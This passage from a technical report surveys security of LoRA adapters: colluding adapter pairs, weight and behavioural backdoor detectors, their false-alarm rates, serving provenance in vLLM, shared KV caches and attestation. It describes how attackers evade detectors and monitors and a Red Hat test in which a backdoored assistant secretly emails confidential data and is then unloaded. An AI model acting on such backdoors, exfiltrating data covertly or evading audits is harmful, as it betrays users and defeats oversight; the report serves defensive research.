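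The claim is right for all subsets but too strong for pairs. If one test takes a minute, testing every pair of the 10,000 adapters would take 95 years on one machine, or about five weeks on a thousand. Many pairs need no test because their adapters are for different bases. If the adapters were spread evenly over ten bases, about five million pairs would remain, and each new upload would add about 1,000 more, or 17 hours of testing on one machine. But testing all 167 billion groups of three among the 10,000 adapters would take a thousand machines more than 300 years.

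An operator can avoid most of this work by permitting only combinations it has tested. An operator that permits 50 specific pairs has only those 50 to test, however many adapters it stores, and one that allows a single adapter per request has none. This reply to Ding works for a service that controls what runs on its machines, but not for a public hub, where people download adapters and combine them elsewhere.

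Such a list could be short, judging by the Alibaba image-service logs that Zhang and colleagues analysed. The 874 adapters could form 381,501 pairs, but only 1,090 processing records involved more than one adapter. Given the number of adapters in each, those records can contain at most 2,033 different pairs, about 0.5% of those possible. Zhang and colleagues say that more than 99.8% of pairs never appear together, but their calculation leaves out rarely used adapters and pairs seen fewer than three times. The limit of 2,033 doesn't depend on those exclusions.

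Testing pairs would not cover everything in the logs, because 336 records involve three or more adapters. The auditor could instead test each complete configuration, including its base and scaling factors. The 1,090 records contain at most 1,090 different configurations, so testing them all at a minute each would take at most about 18 hours.

Allowing only a list of permitted combinations would inconvenience some customers. In 85.8% of the records with several adapters, every pair recurred in the logs. Permitting only those recurring pairs would have blocked about 155 records in 24 days, or 0.2% of all the service's activity. The operator could test a new combination when a customer first asks for it, though the customer would have to wait. A language-model service might see more varied requests than this image service, and one that chooses a new set of 20 adapters for each prompt could not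 use a short list.

The list of approved combinations has to specify exact adapter files and strengths, not just names. The operator can do this by storing each approved sum as a single adapter. Two rank-16 adapters fit exactly into one of rank 32 if the operator stacks their A matrices and places their B matrices side by side, with the scaling included. The auditor can then test that file like any other adapter and record its checksum.

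A standard refusal test on the combined file would have exposed Ding's pairs, because they comply with ordinary harmful requests. It would probably miss a backdoor that needs both the right combination and a trigger. Ding notes that other researchers have split backdoors across several components in this way.

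## How well adapters can be inspected directly

An adapter is easier to inspect for hidden behaviour than a complete model, which has billions of weights and usually no clean copy for comparison. The adapter is small and comes as a separate file, and anyone with the base can work out exactly what it changes. Researchers have used this to look for backdoors without knowing the trigger. Some of their detectors made no mistakes on adapters similar to the ones used to build them, but several did much worse on other models or types of attack.

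### The base as a reference

A calculation called the singular value decomposition splits a weight update into simple patterns:

ΔW = σ₁·u₁·v₁ᵀ + σ₂·u₂·v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣ·uᵣ·vᵣᵀ

Each pattern responds to one input direction, v, and adds one output direction, u. The singular value σ is the pattern's strength, and the patterns are listed from strongest to weakest. A rank-16 adapter on the four attention projections in each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers has at most 16 × 4 × 32 = 2,048 patterns, so an auditor can examine all of them. A single query projection in the base can have up to 4,096.

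The auditor can also run each prompt on the base with and without the adapter, and attribute any difference to the adapter. If others have already studied the base closely, the auditor can use their findings as a reference for what is normal, as LoRA-Patch does with the base's refusal direction.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) looks for backdoors in the strongest patterns of the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base. When the fine-tuned weights were analysed without subtracting the base, detection was perfect for some models and close to random guessing for others, which is some evidence of how much it matters to have the base for comparison.

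Comparing the model with and without the adapter doesn't reveal flaws that the base already had, because they are present in both cases. This kind of adapter audit therefore adds to a base audit but can't replace it.

### Five numbers for each attention matrix

The cheapest detectors use only the adapter file and never run the model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reason that a backdoor often links a trigger to a simple response, which should concentrate the update in a few strong patterns. They take the updates to the four attention projections in the model's 21st layer and calculate five statistics for each:

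- the strength of the strongest pattern, σ₁;
- the size of the whole update, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries;
- the strongest pattern's share of the total, σ₁/(σ₁ + … + σᵣ);
- the entropy of these shares, which is high when the patterns are about equally strong and low when a few dominate;
- the kurtosis of the update's entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest.

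Each adapter is summarized by 20 numbers. A logistic regression converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted a separate detector for each of three bases, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per base. They tested each detector on 50 new clean and 50 new backdoored adapters, and all three detectors classified every adapter correctly.

None of the five statistics would have been enough alone. The table shows how well each one separated backdoored adapters from clean ones among those used for fitting, averaged over the four projections. It reports AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The researchers counted separation in either direction because a backdoor can raise a statistic on one base and lower it on another.

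| Statistic | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest pattern | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Size of the update | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Strongest pattern's share | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Update size was the weakest statistic on every base, so checking only for unusually large updates would miss many of these backdoors. The most useful statistic differed between bases, which is one reason each base needs its own detector.

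The perfect score came from test adapters that closely resembled the ones used for fitting. The clean adapters used different samples from four of the same eight datasets. The backdoored ones used the same two triggers (the rare fragment "cf" and the phrase "Important update:") and the same range of poisoned data, 1% to 5%. The result shows that the detectors recognise new examples of familiar attacks, but not how they would handle an unfamiliar trigger or an adapter that a stranger uploaded to a hub.

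Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector. They acknowledge that an informed attacker could spread the malicious change more evenly over the patterns and projections. Moving it elsewhere in the model might be even simpler. On a combined measure of how well the two groups separated, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 only 0.07. The detector also measures only attention updates, so it has nothing to measure if an adapter changes only the feed-forward matrices, on which the "Amazon" backdoor and one of Lelle's backdoors mostly depended.

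Sometimes an inspector can read part of the planted response directly from the weights. The researchers took the strongest pattern in the output projection of each Llama adapter and listed the 20 tokens that its output direction favoured most. They recorded the position of the first token from the "HACK" family, which belonged to the planted response, or 21 if there was none. The average was 21.0 for clean adapters, 20.35 for adapters with 1% poisoned data, and 4.75 for those with 5%. The word was therefore usually absent at 1% but often near the top of the list at 5%.

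### A detector trained on complete updates

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network on complete adapter updates. The network learns which features separate clean adapters from backdoored ones, rather than using statistics chosen in advance. For Llama 2 7B, the input is the query and value updates in 32 layers, which form 64 matrices with more than a billion entries in total. To train and test such detectors, the researchers built a public collection of 13,300 adapters covering several bases, tasks and attacks.

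Separate detectors for each of seven language models were 98.3% to 100% accurate. In one test on Llama 2 7B, 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy. A detector trained on rank-256 adapters scored at least 96% on adapters of other ranks, from 8 to 2,048.

An unfamiliar type of attack was much harder to detect. The table shows detection accuracy on adapters trained to sort news articles. Half of the adapters are backdoored, so random guessing would score about 50%. The columns show the type of trigger in the test adapters: an inserted sentence, a rare word, an unusual sentence structure, or a biblical style of writing.

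| Detector trained on | Inserted sentence | Rare word | Sentence structure | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 98.3% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 64.3% |
| Rare word | 50.0% | 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Sentence structure | 61.3% | 56.7% | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| Biblical style | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% |
| The other three types | 93% | 90% | 91% | 95% |

Training on several attacks helps a lot. For the last row, Sun and colleagues trained on three types together, using a method that pulls similar adapters closer together in the detector's internal representation, and averaged the weights of three detectors. The result is encouraging, but the fourth attack in each case was still a published type of text trigger on the same task, and a new kind of attack could differ more from the training examples.

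Some of the low scores may come from a badly placed threshold. The detector trained on inserted sentences reached only 64.3% accuracy on the biblical style, but its AUC was 0.965, so it ranked nearly all the backdoored adapters above the clean ones. An auditor could correct this without examples of the new attack by resetting the threshold on clean adapters. A new threshold would help less with the detector trained on rare words, whose AUC on the other attacks was between 0.66 and 0.72.

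A detector trained on ordinary LoRA adapters had an AUC of 0.000 on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts its rank during training. It scored every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one, so resetting the threshold can't correct the error. The detector had evidently learned a difference between the two groups that is reversed in AdaLoRA adapters.

Sun and colleagues also tested attackers who try to evade the detector. Adding random noise to the weights never helped. In a stronger attack, the attacker trained a copy of the detector on the same data, then adjusted the adapter's weights until the copy classified the adapter as clean. The table shows a version of this attack that makes many small adjustments, at three strengths. The figures in the columns for the trigger and ordinary accuracy are averages over the altered adapters.

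| Largest change to a weight | Evaded the detector | Trigger still worked | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 0.0001 | 21% | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| 0.001 | 65% | 78.6% | 97.1% |
| 0.005 | 100% | 40.8% | 83.4% |

The researchers conclude that attackers must sacrifice considerable performance to evade detection. This is true of the last row, but at the middle strength 65% of the adapters escaped, while ordinary accuracy did not fall and trigger success averaged nearly 79%. The adapters that escaped may have had weaker backdoors than those that were caught, which the averages can't show. Still, an attacker who has a copy of the detector can test many versions privately and upload only one that passes.

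### Weight statistics on a larger model

Lelle tried 19 weight statistics on the backdoored prompt-injection filters. At first, one of them worked perfectly on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where all 30 backdoored adapters scored higher than all four clean ones. This statistic divides the size of each matrix's update by a factor that adjusts for the matrix's dimensions, then measures how much the results vary across the adapter's 196 matrices. The calculation took less than a second on an ordinary processor.

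The same statistic was nearly useless on the 7B version of Qwen. The table compares four of the statistics across three bases.

| | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and backdoored adapters | 4 and 30 | 4 and 19 | 3 and 3 |
| AUC, variation in update size | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| AUC, mean update size | 0.98 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| AUC, mean size, feed-forward only | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
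| AUC, ratio of attention to feed-forward size | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

No statistic scored above 0.70 on the larger Qwen. The best one found only nine of the 19 backdoored adapters when Lelle set the threshold high enough to avoid false alarms. Weak backdoors could explain at most six of the ten misses, because only six of the 19 adapters had weak ones. Those six had only three or five poisoned examples each, and their triggers worked about 16% of the time on average.

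Random variation in training explains it better. Each training run starts from a seed, a number that determines the adapter's initial random values and the order of its data. Poisoning shifted the first statistic by about 4.2 times the standard deviation among clean adapters on the smaller Qwen, but by only 0.26 times on the larger one. On the larger model, then, an adapter's seed affected its score more than poisoning did. Adding clean adapters to the comparison would not solve this, because the scores of clean and poisoned adapters overlap.

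The perfect results on Llama are weak evidence. With only three clean and three backdoored adapters, a statistic unrelated to backdoors would still separate the two groups completely, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. Of 19 statistics, one or two would be expected to do so by luck. Four did, but they are closely related to one another. The result for the smaller Qwen is much harder to attribute to luck, since the chance that the four clean adapters would score lowest among 34 by luck is about one in 46,000.

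That result is limited in a different way, because all the clean adapters came from the same training data and settings. Their scores covered a range of less than 3%, and the lowest backdoored score was only about 1% above the highest clean one. A clean adapter for medicine or programming could easily fall outside that range. The threshold set at rank 16 missed all three backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. An operator can read the rank from the configuration file and use a threshold for that rank, but usually doesn't know the adapter's training data or seed.

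Lelle's results also partly contradict the idea behind the five-statistic detector, that a backdoor appears as a few dominant patterns. Lelle rejects this idea, and on the smaller Qwen, measures of how far the strongest patterns dominated had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64. However, the entropy of the feed-forward updates reached an AUC of 0.92 and was lower in backdoored adapters, as the idea predicts. The two studies also used different backdoors and measurements. One planted a fixed response and measured a single layer, while the other changed a yes-or-no label and averaged over the whole adapter. Each study may be right about the adapters it tested, but neither provides a rule that an auditor could apply to both kinds.

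### Trying phrases on the adapted model

Lelle's other detector runs the adapted model. It adds each of 21 phrases to prompt injections and records how often the filter labels them "benign". Its two scores are the average rate across all phrases and the gap between the highest rate and that average. The gap is large when one phrase is unusually effective.

How well this works depends on the phrases. For the 34 adapters on the smaller Qwen, Lelle set each score's threshold just high enough that none of the four clean adapters was flagged. When the phrases included the trigger or other RFC citations, he could identify all 30 backdoored adapters with either score. When he removed all the RFC citations, he identified 25 (83%) using the gap and 26 (87%) using the average. The missed adapters had 15 to 19 poisoned examples, so their triggers worked only some of the time.

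Unlike the weight statistics, the behavioural test worked on other bases without adjustment. Using the gap threshold from the smaller Qwen, 0.025, it correctly classified all seven adapters tested on the larger Qwen and all four on Llama. This is the best evidence that a method can carry over to other bases, though only two of the eleven adapters were clean, one per base.

The second trigger was worded like an official authorisation. When the phrases included neither that trigger nor its variants, the gap was between 0.019 and 0.031 for the three backdoored adapters and 0.029 for a clean one, so it couldn't separate them. The average did a little better, with two of the backdoored adapters above its threshold and one at the borderline.

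The same experiment suggests that the threshold was too low. With the full list of phrases, the clean adapter had a gap of 0.031, so the 0.025 threshold would have flagged it. This list was longer, which makes an unusually large gap more likely by chance. The gap also exceeded the threshold by only 0.6 percentage points, which is less than the effect of a single prompt. Each phrase was tested on 60 injections, so one more "benign" label raises its rate by 1.7 percentage points.

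A filter is easy to test this way because it gives only two answers and the auditor knows which mistake would help an attacker. With a general assistant, the auditor would have to notice a brand name, a dangerous command or a slanted opinion among otherwise normal answers, without knowing which to look for.

### Comparing what the model computes

An auditor can also compare the internal vectors that the model produces with and without the adapter. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that this can reveal what a model's training was about, even on unrelated text. The researchers ran 10,000 samples of web text through a base and its fine-tuned version. At each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the base's vector in the middle layer from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences:

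δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_base)

They interpreted δ in two ways. The first converts it into a list of tokens. For a Qwen model trained on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats, the list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For one trained on risky financial advice, it included "stocks", "options" and "investments". The second adds a multiple of δ to the model's internal vectors while it writes, which exaggerates the effect of the training. With δ added this way, the cat model wrote about a "cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

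To check that they were not overinterpreting these clues, the researchers gave them to an automated investigator based on GPT-5, which could also send questions to both models. Another model graded its conclusions against the true aim of the training. The investigator scored more than twice as high on the general aim as investigators that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as high on specific details. The second ratio is probably so large because chatting alone revealed almost none of the details.

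The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models on seven bases with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give bad advice, which led to wider misalignment, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one was the cat model. None of them had a standard backdoor. The method relies on a shift that appears on ordinary text, where a well-hidden backdoor has almost no effect.

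The trace also seems to depend on how narrow the training data is. The researchers suspect that it is a form of overfitting, in which the model learns a constant shift towards what its training examples have in common. Removing the shift made the models worse on their training data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace, though it sometimes made it harder for the models to learn what was intended. The backdoored adapters in the earlier experiments were already trained on mixed data, about 95% of it clean. An auditor who used this method on a poisoned medical adapter might learn only that it was trained on medical data.

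### Watching for the trigger in use

Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, WeightWatch, looks for the trigger when someone uses it, so nobody has to guess it in advance. The monitor takes the 20 strongest patterns from the updates to each layer's attention output projection and last feed-forward matrix. For a rank-16 adapter, these include everything the adapter can write through those matrices. As the model runs, WeightWatch measures how closely each token's internal vector lines up with each pattern's output direction. It records the highest and lowest values seen on ordinary prompts and flags any later prompt whose values fall outside that range.

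On nine sets of backdoored models, including LoRA adapters with five types of trigger, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered prompts the first time they appeared, and fewer than 1% of harmless prompts. All the triggers made the models comply with harmful requests, so the test doesn't cover backdoors that change a label or insert a brand name.

The same paper shows why inspecting the weights helps. For one backdoored model, the researchers also tried a common method that looks for the main directions of variation in a collection of internal vectors. It separated the triggered prompts when the collection included 313 of them, but not when it included only ten. An auditor may have no triggered prompts at all, but can still examine the patterns in ΔW before anyone has used the trigger.

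The monitor needs many ordinary prompts to learn the normal range. With t directions, the expected false-alarm rate after about n ordinary prompts is at most roughly 2t/n. A rank-16 adapter on a 32-layer model has 2 × 32 × 16 = 1,024 directions, so this limit falls below 1% only after about 205,000 prompts. The actual rate can fall faster, because one unusual prompt often goes outside several ranges at once. But each flagged prompt also widens the range, so the monitor may not flag the same trigger a second time.

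The monitor also doesn't cover every matrix an adapter can change. An adapter made with Hugging Face's default settings changes only the query and value projections, leaving both monitored matrices unchanged. The method as described would have no patterns to monitor for such an adapter, and the auditor would have to extend it to the matrices that did change.

The patterns can also be useful before deployment. Zhong and Raghunathan looked at what the strongest ones responded to in three popular instruction-tuned models and found signs of training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They could confirm such findings for OLMo by searching its public training data. But attackers can also use the patterns. When the researchers used them to steer a model protected with circuit breaking, it complied with 82% of harmful requests.

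### False alarms on a large hub

A detector that raises no false alarms on 50 clean adapters can still have a substantial false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 6%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%. The perfect results from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues are therefore compatible with a rate of almost 6% on each base, even for adapters exactly like the ones they tested. Lelle tested only four clean adapters, and by the same standard, zero false alarms in four is compatible with a true rate of about 53%.

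On a large hub, even a low rate produces many false alarms, because nearly all the adapters are probably clean. Suppose that a hub has 100,000 adapters and 100 of them contain backdoors. Nobody knows the real number, so this is only an illustration. A detector that finds 85% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean adapters would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
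| Backdoored | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,084 | 98,916 | 100,000 |

Only about one in 13 flagged adapters (7.8%) would have a backdoor. If the false-alarm rate were 6%, the detector would wrongly flag 5,994 adapters, and only about one in 72 flagged adapters would have a backdoor. The hub could not reasonably delete everything the detector flagged.

The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.085% for half of the flagged adapters to be bad. Showing that a detector has a rate this low would require testing it on about 3,500 clean adapters with no false alarms. The test adapters would also have to represent what people upload, including unusual ranks, training methods and subjects.

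The scan would still help decide where to look first. If the detector flagged an adapter, its chance of having a backdoor would rise from 0.1% to 7.8%, and if it didn't, the chance would fall to 0.015%. A weight scan that takes a second per adapter could cover the whole hub in about 28 hours on one processor. The slower behavioural test needs 21 × 60 = 1,260 answers per adapter, or 126 million for the hub, but only about 1.4 million for the 1,084 flagged adapters. If the second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would leave 72 backdoored adapters and about 10 clean ones for people to examine. One test or the other would have missed the remaining 28 backdoors.

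A company with 200 adapters would expect only two false alarms at a 1% false-alarm rate, few enough to investigate by hand. Monitoring requests can again produce too many, since a service that handles a million prompts a day could have up to 10,000 false alarms at the same rate.

These calculations assume that the 85% detection rate holds for the attacks people use. An attacker who tests an adapter against a public detector before uploading it can make the real rate much lower, and cryptographic results on undetectable backdoors suggest that better detectors may not always solve this. Scanning adapters one at a time would also miss pairs like Ding's, which remove refusals only when combined, unless the operator scans the combined update too.

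## Knowing which adapter answered a request

Testing or scanning an adapter is useful only if the server runs the file the auditor examined. Serving software usually identifies an adapter by name, and an operator can change the weights assigned to that name while the server is running. If a customer complains about a harmful answer, the name alone may not show which weights produced it or whether anyone had audited them.

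### Loading adapters on a running server

vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, a page of the serving program's documentation, describes several ways to load an adapter. An operator can list adapters when the server starts, giving each a name and a location. Once the server is running, an administrator can send it another name and location, and it loads that adapter without restarting. Plugins make the process automatic. When a request names an adapter that the server doesn't have, a plugin looks for it in a local folder or in Hugging Face repositories that the operator has listed, loads it, and keeps it available for later requests.

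According to vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins*, a plugin loads an adapter from a local folder only if the adapter's configuration file is valid and matches the base model. This check can catch an adapter made for a different base if its maker declared the base correctly, but it doesn't test how the adapted model behaves. The weights in a listed Hugging Face repository can also change, because the owner can upload new ones under the same name.

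vLLM can also replace an adapter's weights while keeping its name. This is useful in reinforcement learning, where a training program keeps sending newer versions to the server. But a log that records only names will have identical entries for answers before and after the replacement.

vLLM turns off runtime adapter loading by default. Its developers warn operators not to use it in production unless the environment is isolated and fully trusted, and they describe downloads from Hugging Face as insecure. According to vLLM's *Security*, the server checks the same access key for chat requests and adapter loading. An operator who gives customers a key therefore needs another way to stop them from loading adapters, such as a proxy in front of the server. A separate function that updates the model's own weights requires no key. Someone who could reach it might change W₀ in memory while the file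 on disk still matched its checksum.

### When the name is right but the model is different

vLLM's list of available models gives each adapter's name, its location and, if the operator supplied it, the name of its base. None of these identifies the exact weights, and even the exact weights don't determine the whole update. To improve performance, an operator can apply adapters to only some of the matrices. An adapter that an auditor tested in full might then run without its feed-forward part. The "Amazon" backdoor became much weaker without that part, so this setting can change a model's behaviour considerably.

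A request that doesn't name an adapter may still use one. For models that accept sound or images, an operator can assign a default adapter to each type of input. vLLM applies only one adapter per prompt, so it applies neither default if a prompt contains two types of input that each have one.

A customer can also ask for an adapter and get an answer from the base alone. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, a guide to its Dynamo serving software, lists this problem in its troubleshooting section. The adapter's name may be wrong, or the server handling the request may not have loaded it. If prefill and decode run on different machines, the operator must load the adapter on both. If the missing adapter was meant to make the model more cautious, the customer gets the less cautious base.

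### Red Hat's disappearing backdoor

In September 2026, the software company Red Hat reproduced an attack that originsec had demonstrated. Red Hat's test used an assistant for drug researchers that could send email, built from a Qwen2.5 base model with about half a billion weights and a 35 MB adapter. The trigger was the topic of confidential drug data, so a search for one suspicious phrase would not have found it.

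Red Hat tried four prompts, and the base model handled them all normally. With the adapter loaded, the assistant answered a public question and sent an ordinary email correctly. For the two prompts that contained confidential data, it also emailed the data to an outside address and didn't mention this in its reply. The data were invented, and the email tool only wrote to a local file.

Red Hat had loaded the adapter through vLLM's runtime feature and unloaded it afterwards, so the server again listed only the base. An auditor arriving then could correctly report that the base was genuine and behaved normally, and would see no sign of what had happened earlier. Red Hat claims that such an attack leaves nothing behind except a routine log entry, but this may be an overstatement. The server has to read the adapter from somewhere, and a copy could remain there, though an operator should not have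 to rely on finding it.

Four prompts on a very small model show that the attack can work, but not how reliably. Red Hat also sells the security products that the article recommends, but much of the article's advice doesn't depend on them. It advises operators to keep runtime loading off, load approved adapters at startup, identify each one by its checksum, and include confidential-looking data in their tests.

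### Caches that mix adapters

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions to its assistant. A server can keep the KV cache for that text and reuse it, which shortens prefill. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, found that reusing the cache for 2,119 tokens of shared text on one GPU cut the time to the first token of the answer from 150 milliseconds to 33.

The cache's contents depend on the adapter as well as the text, so the server has to index each entry by both. vLLM does this in each server's local cache, and NVIDIA's Dynamo uses the adapter's name when it looks for servers with matching entries. But some operators also connect several servers to a larger external cache.

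Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, examined three connectors between vLLM and a shared KV cache. All three identified cache entries by the text and a few general details of the model, but not by the adapter. If one server processes a prompt with adapter A and stores the result, another server that receives the same prompt for adapter B will load A's entry and then write the answer with B's weights. This produces no error and can happen without an attacker.

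To measure the damage, the researchers trained two adapters to label film reviews, one normally and one with positive and negative reversed. On 100 short reviews, the reversed adapter was 94% accurate by its own rule, but 64% accurate when it used the other adapter's cache. On 200 longer reviews, its accuracy fell from 94.5% to 71.5%. In another test, accuracy fell from 92% to 76% when only a quarter of the cached text came from the other adapter, and stayed near 76% when all of it did.

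Adapters with opposite aims are close to a worst case, so a medical and a legal adapter might interfere with each other less. Song and colleagues also didn't test refusals, and a cache from an adapter without guardrails might make a safe adapter more likely to comply with a harmful request.

How often the problem occurs depends on how the operator distributes requests. In a test with four servers, 10% of requests used a cache from the wrong configuration when the researchers balanced the load across servers, but almost none did when they kept sending related requests to the same server. The configurations in this test differed in numerical precision, not in their adapters, but the connectors ignored both.

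SGLang, another serving program, files cache entries under an identifier based on the adapter's name and location. This kept two adapters' entries separate in a test with 200 reviews. But when the researchers replaced an adapter's weights without changing its name, a server running the new version loaded the old version's cache.

Song and colleagues fixed this in SGLang by calculating a fingerprint from the adapter's contents. This took about one second the first time for a 40 MB adapter, and they found no measurable slowdown when the server later used the cache. The main drawback is storage, because four configurations need four cached copies of the same text. Their fix for vLLM still uses the adapter's name, so it separates different adapters but may not separate two versions of the same one.

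Some developers share caches between adapters on purpose. When several agents work on one long task, each normally builds its own cache of the same text. Jeon, Ha and Kim (2026) observed in *LRAgent* that the parts the base computes are highly similar across agents, and that most of the differences come from the adapters' outputs. They propose a way for the agents to share caches. An auditor would need to test such a system with sharing switched on.

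### Leaks that don't depend on adapters

A shared cache can leak information between customers even when they all use the same base without an adapter. If a customer sends a guessed text and the answer starts unusually quickly, someone else has probably sent that text recently. OSV's *GHSA-4qjh-9fv9-r85r* (2025), a security notice about this leak in vLLM, rates its severity as low and reports that timing could distinguish cached from uncached text with an AUC of 0.99 when the shared text was only 8 tokens long.

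Addagada notes that current versions of vLLM store text in blocks of 16 tokens, which makes it impractical to guess a free-form prompt piece by piece. But many business prompts follow a template, and someone who knows the template can use a single request to check whether a particular account number is in the cache.

vLLM's developers recommend giving each customer a salt, a secret value that becomes part of the cache key. Customers with different salts can't reuse each other's entries, but vLLM doesn't add salts by default. The shared-cache connectors that Song and colleagues examined left out the salt as well as the adapter. From timing alone, the researchers could pick out a supposedly protected customer's prompt from 100 candidates 93% of the time.

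Filing entries by adapter partly protects against this leak, because outsiders who can't use a customer's private adapter can't match its entries. It doesn't protect customers who share the base or a popular adapter.

Other flaws in vLLM have mixed up requests without involving adapters. NVD's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail* describes one that let someone construct a prompt with the same cache key as a different prompt, so the server could reuse the wrong computation. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) describes a calculation error in versions before 0.27.0 that could give one user part or all of another user's result from the same batch. vLLM's developers have fixed both flaws. A record of the base and adapter would not explain a strange answer caused by either flaw, so an operator investigating one would also need to know which version of vLLM was running.

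### What a sufficient record contains

To establish later which configuration answered a request, an operator needs to record:

- a checksum of the base weights, and the numerical precision in which the server ran them;
- a checksum of each adapter's weights and configuration file;
- the scaling the server applied, including its sign, and the matrices it applied the adapter to;
- the composition, meaning every adapter in use and the method of combining them;
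- the times at which the server loaded, replaced and unloaded each adapter;
- any change the server made to an adapter's effect, such as compression or early release;
- the version of the serving software and its cache settings.

This needn't take much space. The operator can write the record once for each configuration, calculate its checksum, and store only that checksum with each request. A SHA-256 checksum takes 32 bytes, so a million requests would add 32 MB. With early release, the operator would also have to store the step at which the server dropped the adapter, since that can differ between requests.

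Red Hat also advises recording who trained an adapter, on which base and with what data. These details would help an investigator find out why an adapter misbehaved, though they aren't needed to identify the adapter.

A record like this is only as reliable as the operator who keeps it. The checksums must also match the weights the server loaded into memory, which may differ from the file on disk.

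### Signatures and protected hardware

A maker or auditor can sign an adapter's checksum with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed it and that the file hasn't changed since. Red Hat recommends this. If the server accepted only signed files, it would stop someone from quietly replacing an approved adapter. But the maker of a backdoored adapter can sign it too. Signatures on separate adapters also don't cover their combination, so both adapters in one of Ding's colluding pairs could have valid signatures. An auditor could cover the combination by signing the record of the whole configuration.

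Even with a valid signature, a server that checks a file and then reopens it to load it leaves a gap in which someone could replace the file. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a prototype that closes this gap. Intel TDX is a processor feature that isolates a virtual machine from the company that owns the hardware. It can also produce an attestation, a signed report that lets outsiders verify which software the virtual machine started with.

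In the prototype, the customer and the adapter's owner each check the attestation. The owner then sends the key that decrypts the adapter, and the customer sends a prompt. The server reads the model files into memory, verifies them and passes the same bytes to the program that runs the model. When the researchers replaced the base's file after the check, none of the 180 answers changed, but all 180 changed in a version that reopened the file after checking it. Storing the files on a read-only disk also prevents the replacement.

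Li and colleagues also checked that the adapter affected the output, since a server can load the right file but fail to apply it. Switching the adapter off changed the output in all 144 comparisons. Setting its scaling to zero gave the same output as switching it off.

The protected service took about 0.9% longer than running the same model directly inside the same virtual machine. This figure leaves out any slowdown from the protected hardware, because both measurements used it.

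The prototype is far from a server with thousands of adapters. It runs one fixed adapter on a model with 0.6 billion weights, on a CPU rather than a GPU, and handles one request at a time. The researchers leave switching between adapters to future work. Their strict security policy rejected the cloud provider's platform as out of date, so they had to relax the policy for the experiments. The threat model excludes side channels in the processor.

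The design keeps the adapter secret from the customer, so the customer can't scan its weights. An auditor that both sides trust could examine the adapter and sign its checksum, and the attested software could check that signature before loading the adapter. The attestation would then show that the server ran the audited adapter, but the customer would still be relying on the quality of the audit to know whether the adapter is safe.

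### Legal responsibility for an adapted model

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Training an adapter almost never takes close to one third of the computing used to train the base model. *Deep Ignorance* stress-tested models by training them on up to 305 million tokens, a lot for fine-tuning, but the original training used 550 billion. If each token takes about the same amount of computing, the stress test used less than 0.06% of the original total and would have had to be about 600 times as large to reach one third.

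The computing power used to train an adapter is also a poor measure of how much it changes a model's behaviour. Someone who trained an adapter to remove refusals with little computing power, as Lermen and colleagues did, would not count as a model provider under the one-third criterion.

The criterion is guidance and not part of the Act, so the Commission can revise it without new legislation. It determines only who has the duties of a model provider. An adapter's maker, or the operator who serves it, may have other duties under the Act's rules for AI systems or under other laws. But where the criterion applies, the base's developer must document the base, while the maker of an ordinary adapter has no equivalent duty to document the adapted model.
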